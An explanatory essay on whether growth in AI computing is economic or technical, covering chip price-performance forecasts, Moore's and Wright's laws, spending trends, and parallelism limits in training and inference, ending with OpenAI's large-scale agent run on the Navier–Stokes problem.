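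The rental market showed signs of easing in late 2026. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It also offered H200s for early 2027 at around $5. SpaceX needed new customers because Anthropic had declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, so the cuts may reflect SpaceX's own situation more than the whole market.

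Memory may take longer to get cheaper. TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through 2027, though by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half. The memory makers predict shortages until 2028 or 2030, but they profit if customers believe this. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School points out that earlier memory booms ended when new factories opened, and he expects new factories to open in late 2027 or 2028.

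## Is the growth economic rather than technical?

The growth in computing per dollar has had both technical and economic causes, and their relative importance depends on what counts as "economic". Competition and better manufacturing can lower the price of a chip without making it faster. Cheaper computing can also attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next generation of chips. Buyers can also spend more even when prices don't fall, which increases total computing but does not by itself increase computing per dollar. In AI, extra spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in total computing since about 2018.

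### The argument from price

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, clearly states the economic reading, as do its author's replies to critics. The author added one machine to Kurzweil's graph, AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations a second. The card seemed to be on trend. The author then used a super-exponential curve fitted to the graph to calculate that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023.

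Other recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years. The author argued that each kind of hardware starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a study of graphics chips alone would catch only one such cycle and miss the jump to the next kind. Extending an ordinary exponential from 2023 gave about 10 times as much computing per dollar by 2030, while the super-exponential gave closer to 1,000 times as much.

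Commenters objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms. The author replied that the curve shows computing power divided by price. As demand for AI grew, economies of scale and better manufacturing might make chips so cheap that the curve would keep rising even if chips got little faster. The author called this "primarily an economic argument".

The reply is arithmetically correct, but it depends on a very large fall in price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew 62 percent a year. Seven years at that rate multiplies performance by 29, so a thousandfold gain in performance per dollar would also require prices to fall 34-fold. The successor to a chip that sold for $30,000 in 2023 would have to cost less than $900, but Nvidia's launch prices have been rising.

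One commenter thought that much of the fall in price could come from Nvidia cutting its profits, which the press reported as 80 to 90 percent of the sale price. Another commenter checked the company's accounts. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion, production costs of $17 billion and research costs of $9 billion. Selling at production cost would have given buyers 3.6 times as much computing per dollar, or 2.3 times if the price also covered research. Either gain could happen only once. AMD, which made the card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had almost no profit to give up.

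Electricity also limits how far lower chip prices can reduce the cost of computing. An H100 that draws 700 watts around the clock for four years uses about $2,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a purchase price of $26,000. Even if the chip were free, its owner's total cost would fall only about fourteenfold. Reducing it further would require chips that do more work per unit of energy, which is a technical improvement.

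Physics also limits that improvement, though the limit is far away. The commenter who raised the size of atoms also cited Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The commenter expected practical machines to need more than 100 kT per bit because of thermal noise.

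The author also suggested that an economic exponential inside a technological one easily produces a super-exponential, but combining the two in a ratio of speed to price gives only a faster exponential. If speed doubles every two years and price halves every two years, speed per dollar doubles every year, and the graph is a steeper straight line on a log scale. It bends upward only if one of the two rates increases. The author thought the economic rate was probably increasing, but gave no data.

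### The forecast and the record

The author described the fit as "eyeballed" and the thousandfold figure as approximate. One commenter asked how the curve could yield a thousandfold gain in seven years, and it seems that it couldn't. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives a 184-fold gain over that period. Kurzweil's 2001 formula, whose doubling time was almost the same in 2023 and keeps shrinking, gives about 260-fold.

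The starting point is doubtful as well. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023. At the RX 7600's price, it bought 8 × 10¹³, less than a hundredth of that. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 still leaves a roughly eightyfold gap. A point that far off can look close to the line on a graph covering more than twenty orders of magnitude.

After criticism, the author added a table of four chips that mixed different kinds of operation. It lists the RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, at 83 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A commenter pointed out that this was the speed of the card's general-purpose units, and that its matrix units could reach 1,321 trillion if half the numbers were zeros, the assumption used for the H100. In the table, the H100 gives 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the RTX 4090. If the RTX 4090 is counted the same way as the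 H100, it gives 6.4 times as much per dollar as the H100.

The post has better support for its claim that growth accelerated in the past. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six long data series on storage, transmission and calculation, and rejected steady exponential growth for all six. The series include plain calculations per second, so the acceleration doesn't depend on dividing by price.

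The same paper gives little support for extending the curve. It compares three shapes: a double exponential like Kurzweil's, two straight segments with a break between them, and a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. All three fit the past about equally well and then "diverge wildly". The double exponential narrowly came third on a score that penalises extra parameters. The paper calls such fits unreliable as forecasts.

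*What Next?*, an essay on research goals in computing, divides the record into three straight segments. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Under this description, growth can also slow down, because the next segment could be flatter.

AI Impacts (2017) found that the lowest price of computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because it used the 32-bit speed of graphics chips and Nvidia introduced its matrix units the same year. One commenter on the 2023 post also saw a slowdown in Wikipedia's table of computing prices, which AI Impacts had called dubious. In that table, a hundredfold gain took six years up to 2003, the next took nine years up to 2012, and the next took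 eleven years up to the RX 7600.

Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 provides a test of the forecast partway through its seven years. The table shows what each rate implies for 2023 to 2025 and for the full seven years.

| Growth path | Yearly gain | Early 2023 to late 2025 | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 post, super-exponential | 2.7 times | 15 times | 1,000 times |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 2.2 times | 8 times | 260 times |
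| Tenfold every 4 years (the older trend) | 1.8 times | 5 times | 56 times |
| Epoch AI's fitted trend | 1.49 times | 3 times | 16 times |
| 2023 post, ordinary exponential | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| Tenfold every 10–16 years (AI Impacts, 2017) | 1.15–1.26 times | 1.5–1.9 times | 3–5 times |

Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold rise, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. That matches the ordinary exponential that the post's author thought too cautious. To reach 1,000 times the starting level by early 2030, price-performance would now have to quadruple every year.

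The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch averages all purchases while the post plotted a single good-value card. But even the best-value chip in Epoch's data at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, gave only 6.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the average purchase of early 2023. Epoch's uncertainty range for the trend, 36 to 66 percent growth a year, implies a 9- to 35-fold increase over seven years. A new kind of hardware could still appear before 2030, as the author hoped, but it would have to do so soon and reach mass production quickly.

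If a forecast of 1,000-fold growth were followed by only 16-fold growth, it would be wrong by a factor of about 60, which would be unusual. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that accumulate. The range of plausible outcomes therefore widens with time, but it stays centred on the existing trend.

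### Cheaper production

Gordon Moore's prediction began as a claim about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the cost per component against the number of components on a chip. At first, adding components makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past some number, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again.

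As a simplified example, suppose a chip costs $10 to make, each component has a 2 percent chance of failing, and one failure ruins the chip.

| Components per chip | Chips that work | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 |
| 100 | 13% | $0.75 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.84 |

The cost per component is lowest at about 50 components, as Moore estimated in 1965. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 0.1 percent, the minimum moves to about 1,000 components and the cost per component falls to under 3 cents. Reducing defects is a technical improvement, and its whole benefit here is a lower price.

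Moore expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to reach 1,000 by 1970, and that cost to fall to a tenth. A chip would then have twenty times as many components and cost twice as much, so Moore's law was never a forecast of cheaper chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the line behind it ran through only five points, each showing the lowest-cost number of components for a year between 1959 and 1964.

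Moore's article treats physics and cost together throughout. He wrote that engineering effort alone could raise the share of working chips as far as was "economically justified", but that manufacturers had no reason to do this because packaging cost much more than the silicon. He also noted that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. A decade later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he attributed much of the growth in the number of components per chip to tighter packing rather than to larger chips. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone would fit about 25 times as many components into the same area.

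Another explanation for falling costs is production experience. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If it holds for chips, selling more of them makes them cheaper, and the growth is economic in a strong sense. The rival hypothesis is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however many units the industry makes.

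In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and other hypotheses on 62 technologies, including transistors and memory chips. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

The reason is that output usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost and cumulative output follow

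cost = B × e^(−mt)

output = A × e^(gt)

where t is time. Eliminating t leaves

cost = constant × output^(−m/g)

and this is Wright's law. If cost halves every two years while cumulative output doubles every year, for example, each doubling of output goes with a 29 percent fall in cost. An observer can't tell from those data whether experience or the passing of time lowered the cost. Across the 62 technologies, the exponents that Nagy and colleagues measured cluster tightly around m/g. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the forecast errors of the two laws were also highly correlated.

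A formula based only on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, also did nearly as well, though it was worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues concluded that both scale and learning matter. They wrote that separating Wright's law from Moore's would take more cases in which output did not grow at a steady rate than their database contained.

AI chips may be such a case. The computing power sold each quarter grew at a rate of about six times a year in 2023 and 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the gain in computing power per dollar came after mid-2024, with the Blackwell chips, whereas a simple version of Wright's law would predict the fastest gains in or just after 2023, when sales grew fastest. This is only weak evidence against Wright's law, because the law concerns production costs rather than prices set in a shortage,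 and because a new chip takes years to design. Still, the gain seems to have come from a better product rather than from growing sales making the same product cheaper.

### Demand that grows as prices fall

Cheaper computing pays for further progress only if buyers respond by buying a lot more of it. Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1 percent fall in price. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the price raises sales by 41 percent and the industry's revenue falls by 29 percent. If it is 1.5, sales nearly triple and revenue rises by 41 percent, which leaves chipmakers with more money to develop the next generation of chips.

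*The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q 2005), by the economist John Quiggin, applied the idea to Kurzweil's forecasts. If the elasticity were below one, computers would do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and computing would shrink as a share of the economy. If it were above one, computing's share would keep rising, and a growing part of the economy would improve at the speed of computer hardware. Steady growth between these outcomes required an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed that the true figure was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". A reader replied that it had to be above one, given how far computers had spread since the 1940s.

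Quiggin wondered whether there was a reason for the value to be near one, and mentioned weather forecasting, where steady improvements seem to need exponentially more computing. He hadn't worked the idea through, but it does give that result. Suppose the value of computing to a user is a × ln(C), where C is the amount bought and a is a constant, so that every doubling adds the same benefit. At a price p, the user chooses C to maximise

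a × ln(C) − p × C

The user's best choice is C = a/p, so spending, p × C, always equals a. When the price halves, the user buys twice as much, so the elasticity is exactly one.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found this kind of relationship in several fields. Ten times as much computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and added 242 points to chess programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Chess programs used 38 percent more computing power each year, enough to account for about 34 of the 38 Elo points they gained annually.

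The simple model predicts constant spending, but spending rose. Thompson and colleagues found that the people who built these systems increased their computing power faster than hardware improved, and "paid handsomely" to do so. Better results must have become more valuable to them, or their budgets grew for some other reason. Either would be a shift in demand rather than a response to lower prices.

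The recent AI boom shows such a shift more clearly. According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024, from $3.8 billion to $27 billion a quarter, while performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent. Over the next six quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold and spending 2.2-fold. Spending therefore grew fastest before computing got much cheaper. An elasticity calculated by dividing the total growth in purchases by the total gain in performance per dollar would be about four, but it would mostly reflect the excitement that followed ChatGPT.

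Rising demand for AI can also raise prices, as it did in 2026 for memory and rented chips. The 2023 post predicted that this demand would lower chip prices, and over a decade it may, once new factories open.

### More spending

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three sources of growth in training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) for leading models since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53, and the performance of each chip by 1.41. Counted in doublings, more chips contributed 41 percent of the growth in compute and longer runs 33 percent, together almost three-quarters. Better chips contributed 27 percent (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding).

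The ranges around these figures are moderate, at 1.50 to 1.91 for the number of chips, 1.37 to 1.71 for training time and 1.36 to 1.48 for chip performance. Multiplying the three medians gives growth of 3.6 times a year, while the direct estimate for training compute is 4.2. Epoch attributes the difference to models with missing data. If the analysis covers only the five largest models at a time instead of ten, the share of growth that comes from using more chips rises to 48 percent. Developers may also have used their chips about 10 percent more fully each year, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models and left it out.

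Epoch AI listed the same three sources in November 2026 but did not update the split. It estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5. In separate work, it found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year over the same period. That accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, a smaller share than in the older split, so more chips and better chips must together account for a larger share. Training time can't keep growing at this rate for long.

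Other data on AI give similar shares for spending. The last column below is calculated from the growth rates, again by counting doublings.

| What grew | Growth in computing | Growth in spending or chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 times a year | 1.9 times a year | 70% |
| Training of leading models since 2018 | 3.6 times a year | 2.6 times a year | 73% |
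| AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40 times in total | 16 times in total | 75% |
| Training of frontier language models since 2020 | 5 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 78% |

The first row uses figures from Pilz and colleagues and the others use figures from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies. The second row counts chips and hours rather than dollars. Newer chips cost more, so counting dollars would probably raise that row's share.

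Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and also attributes most of this longer-run growth to spending. If throughput per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as in Epoch's older data on graphics chips, that improvement would account for about a fifth of the growth. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

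This is strong evidence that the growth of AI computing has been mostly economic, but not that the growth of price-performance has been. A company that doubles its budget gets twice as much computing, but the same amount per dollar. Kurzweil's graph would look the same if every AI company had kept its 2018 budget, unless the extra money also changed the chips.

### Does money change the chips?

Over several years, the growth almost certainly depends on rising sales. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* cites Steve Jurvetson's observation, called "Moore's Second Law", that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every three years, which is about tenfold every decade. If sales did not grow, each chip would have to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost after a decade, and eventually nobody would build the next factory.

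Yet Jurvetson himself argues in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that the pace of innovation is "exogenous to the economy", because neither the Great Depression nor the world wars changed the long-term curve. But a five-year slump is hard to see on a graph that covers more than a century and many orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's data also show a change around the Second World War, the largest in the record. The military paid for ENIAC, so wartime spending seems to have sped up the technology.

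A more careful argument for technical causes compares different technologies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates inventors who combine existing ideas into new designs. In the model, a technology improves quickly if engineers can change one component without disturbing the others, and if its performance responds strongly to changes in design, such as making parts smaller. The paper concludes that these properties, rather than research budgets or talent, explain at least part, and possibly most, of a technology's rate of improvement.

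This is a plausible explanation of why chips improved so much faster than car engines, which also had large markets and well-funded engineers. Shrinking a transistor made it cheaper, faster and more efficient at once, and few other products can be improved in so many ways by a single change. But the explanation comes from a simulation, and it addresses why technologies improve at different rates more than why one of them speeds up or slows down. It also doesn't show that chips would have improved as fast with a tenth of the money.

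No calculation can fully divide the credit between money and physics, because the growth required both. Suppose a new factory costs $20 billion and halves the cost of a transistor. Removing either the money or the workable way to shrink transistors would eliminate the whole gain, so you could credit each with 100 percent of it. The percentages for chips, time and performance in training runs avoid this problem only because they describe what grew without explaining why.

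Clock speed is the best example of a limit that money did not remove. Intel and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to keep raising it after 2004, but leakage and heat stopped them. The industry kept investing, but in more cores and matrix units.

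## When can cheap computing replace fast computing?

Cheap computing can replace fast computing when a job splits into parts that many machines can do at the same time. Most jobs split only partly. Training and running an AI model both involve long chains of steps that have to happen in order, so extra chips speed them up only to a point.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor. A share p of the work splits evenly among any number of processors, and the rest, 1 − p, has to run in sequence. On n processors the sequential part still takes 1 − p of an hour, while the divisible part takes p/n. Adding the two gives the new running time, and therefore

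speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95 percent of a one-hour job can be split among processors, the sequential part takes three minutes. Ten processors finish the job 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred processors 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20, however many processors are used, because the sequential part still takes three minutes.

The limit is tighter if the cheap processors are also slow. Suppose a buyer can choose between one fast processor and any number of cheap ones that run at a tenth of its speed. The sequential part now takes 30 minutes, so the cheap processors can at best halve the time. In general, if the fast processor is k times as fast, cheap ones can beat it only if the sequential share of the work is below 1/k.

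John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. Suppose a thousand processors work for an hour and spend 5 percent of that time on sequential work. One processor would need 0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000 hours for the same job, or about 950 hours. The general formula is

scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × n

where p is now the divisible share of the time on the large machine.

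Both formulas are correct, but Amdahl's applies to a job of fixed size and Gustafson's to a job that grows with the machine. Gustafson's also assumes that only the divisible part grows, but often the sequential part grows too. If a weather model's grid cells are made half as wide in all three dimensions, the model has eight times as many cells, but it also needs twice as many time steps, each half as long. More processors can handle the extra cells, but the time steps must still run in order because each depends on the result of the one before.

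Neither formula includes the time that processors spend exchanging data, which can make a large machine slower than a small one.

### Updates that must follow one another

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For each update, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and calculate how to change every weight to reduce the error. The next batch has to use the new weights, so the updates must happen one after another. Each update also contains a shorter sequence of steps, because each layer of the model works on the output of the one before.

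The text within a batch is divisible. Thousands of chips can each process some of it and then combine their results, which lets a developer replace many small updates with fewer large ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe an ideal range in which one update on a batch n times as large does the work of n updates. Beyond that range the gains shrink. Each batch gives only an estimate of the best direction for the weights, and once the estimate is accurate, more text barely improves it. They use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

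progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + c/b)

Here b is the batch size and c is the "critical" batch size. A batch of size c achieves half of the greatest possible progress per update, and a batch of size 10c achieves 91 percent. Going from c to 10c therefore takes ten times as much computing per update but reduces the number of updates by only 45 percent. No batch size can reduce the number of updates by more than half compared with c.

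The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because smaller errors take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a thousand times as much compute could use batches about three times as large. DeepSeek's developers found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches about ten times as large.

### What limits a training run

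Every step in the chain also takes a minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication, including passing on the result, takes about 9 millionths of a second. In their example, a model with 100 layers needs 400 of these multiplications in sequence for each update. An update then takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, however many chips are used, so a three-month run can fit at most about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch and the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

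Long before that point, chips start to spend too much time moving data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. Splitting the work more finely makes that reuse harder. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication is like the volume of a block, and the data is like its surface. If a cube is cut into eight equal cubes, one per chip, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data as one chip would for the whole cube.

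Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on H100s starts to waste much of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above that, adding chips still speeds up training, but each chip does less useful work. In one typical case, eight times as many chips train four times as fast, which doubles the cost of each useful operation. Close to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips no longer speeds up training.

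In late 2024, when the largest run was about a hundredth of the lower threshold, they expected leading runs to reach that threshold in about three years and the upper one in about seven. Both thresholds are very uncertain because they depend on the square of the batch size. If batches could grow as fast as DeepSeek's developers found, the lower threshold would rise to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Faster connections would also help, though mainly when combined with shorter delays. Making the links between all the chips as fast as those inside one server would raise the lower threshold to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and cutting every delay to a tenth would raise it to 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Cheaper arithmetic would not change it. But money may well be the limit first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

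### Why not just train for longer?

A developer who can't use more chips at once can run the same chips for longer, and training runs have become about 40% longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and training methods improve in the meantime.

Suppose a company has a fixed budget and must finish a model by a certain date. If it starts earlier it trains for longer, but with worse chips and methods. If those improve exponentially at a rate g, a run of length t achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

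t × e^(−gt)

This is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch estimates that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and that better methods make training three times as efficient each year. Adding the logarithms gives g = ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4 a year, so 1/g is 8.6 months. The uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

On that trend, the leading runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If methods improved faster, at sixfold a year (the top of Epoch's range), the limit would fall to less than six months.

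The calculation is a simplification. New chips arrive in jumps, and Epoch thinks developers can add them mid-run. Companies may also end a run earlier to release a model before their competitors do. Still, longer runs can't replace more chips indefinitely. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the thresholds rise with the square of a run's length, so going from three months to nine would give a one-time ninefold increase.

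### Why each word needs the last

A finished model also generates text one token at a time. The chips process the text so far and calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A thousand chips can't generate a thousand parts of one answer at the same time, because each part depends on what comes before it.

When a model reads a question, the chips can process all the words in parallel, because they are available at the start. This is one reason input costs less than output. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token that Claude Fable 5.2 writes as for one it reads, and OpenAI's ratio for GPT-6 Astra is the same.

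Serving several users together makes generating text cheaper. In an ordinary model, the chips have to read all the weights from memory for every token, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for one user. If requests from many users run in one batch, each reading of the weights serves them all. But the chips still have to read the stored record of each user's conversation separately.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses Mistral Large 2 as an example. Its weights take up 244 gigabytes, and each user with a 100,000-token conversation adds 36 gigabytes. The table uses those figures for a server with eight H100s, each costing $2 an hour and reading 3.3 terabytes a second. It counts only the time spent reading memory.

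| Users in the batch | Data read for each new token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 GB | 94 | $47 |
| 4 | 388 GB | 68 | $16 |
| 10 | 604 GB | 44 | $10 |

Ten users served together each pay less than a quarter as much per token as one user served alone, but their answers take more than twice as long. The cost can't fall below about $6, because reading one user's own conversation costs that much.

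Sharing a chip among users works better when their conversations are short. Erdil's simplest formula implies that about 300 users could share each reading of a 16-bit model from an H100's memory before arithmetic became the limit. Within that range, the cost per token is inversely proportional to the batch size, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). Real savings are smaller than this rule predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs 2.6-fold, less than half the predicted sixfold saving.

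The loss of speed can be large. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists benchmark runs in which the model Kimi K3 generated 220 tokens a second for a single user on Nvidia's B300 chips. When many users shared the chips, each got 50 tokens a second, at an estimated cost of 10 cents per million tokens.

### Why more chips stop helping

A provider can also speed up answers by spreading the model over more chips, so that each reads fewer weights. But the chips have to combine their results four times in every layer, and this takes longer when there are more of them. Erdil's simple formula for N chips is

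time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + size of weights / (N × memory speed)

where µs stands for millionths of a second. The table applies it to Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, with about 300 users in each batch and H100s at $2 an hour.

| Chips | Time spent combining results | Time spent reading weights | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
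|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 89 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 | $0.09 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | $1.13 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 82 | $9.00 |

Answers are fastest with 26 chips. With 100 chips, they are slower and cost more than five times as much, so even a provider with free chips wouldn't use that many for one copy of the model. The useful setups range from the cheapest to the fastest. On a graph of cost against speed, they form a frontier, where a provider can't gain speed without raising the cost.

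The formula leaves out limits on how much data the network can carry. Including them makes the frontier steeper, because very fast service then requires small batches.

Newer chips have moved the frontier much less than their gains in arithmetic speed would suggest. An H100 does about eight times as many 16-bit operations a second as a V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2017. But in Erdil's fuller model, the greatest possible speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 tokens a second on V100s to 152 on H100s. One reason, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, is that the delay before a GPU starts to receive data has not improved, even though the amount of data it can read per second rises two- to threefold each generation.

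Software can recover some speed. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly guesses several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which turns part of the chain into parallel work. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts each guess with 80 percent probability, the method raises speed by two-thirds for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for the 405-billion-weight version, at about the same cost per token. Because some guesses are wrong, one check at that acceptance rate yields at most five tokens on average, however many the small model guesses.

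SemiAnalysis also describes TileRT, a program that overlaps calculation, memory access and communication. On one server with Nvidia B200 chips, it ran the Chinese model GLM-5 at 500 tokens a second for each user. That was about three times as fast as ordinary software on the newer GB300 system. At equal cost per token, TileRT was up to twice as fast as ordinary software.

### The price of a faster answer

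AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. The table shows prices per million output tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. "Batch" is for customers who can wait for their results.

| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the fast version as the same model, configured to favour speed over cost efficiency. It generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second as the standard version. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same 2.5-fold gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a target of more than 80 tokens a second. The customer gets the same quality of answer in every column but pays four times as much for the fast service as for batch.

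These prices include profit, so they show only roughly what speed costs to provide. They can also change quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Fast mode now costs twice the normal price. Better software, newer chips or a smaller profit margin could each explain the drop.

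Some customers evidently value speed highly. To match what providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth about eight times as much. This estimate is indirect and can't apply to every use. Anthropic, for example, recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long tasks that an agent does alone.

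No system in SemiAnalysis's agent test reached 200 tokens a second per user, so the fastest service may not be available for agents at any price. SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of a later version of the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about one cent per million tokens when it runs at 50 tokens a second on B300 chips. A company that wants more work from its agents at that speed has to run more of them.

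### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI did this on a very large scale in September 2026, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

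If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years in less than four days. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, which would average 41 tokens a second per agent, slightly less than users got in the shared Kimi K3 test. A single agent would have had to write about 410,000 tokens a second to produce as much text in the same time. That is roughly 800 times TileRT's record, so even the fastest single agent could not have done this much work in four days.

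The figure of 100 agent-years is probably too high. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems only after a smaller group of nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If that group started at the same time as the others, the agents that moved over worked on the problem for at most about 38 hours. Ten thousand agents working for 38 hours would make about 43 agent-years, and each would have written about 95 tokens a second. The token count is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when each agent joined.

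The work suited a large group because the agents rarely needed to communicate. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, whereas the chips in a training run have to exchange results many times within a single update. Groups of agents could also try different approaches, and only one had to succeed.

Other parts of the work had to happen in order. The Euler result came before the main effort on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's researchers later used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

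The cost was high but affordable for a large company. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a stronger internal model and has not published what it costs to run.

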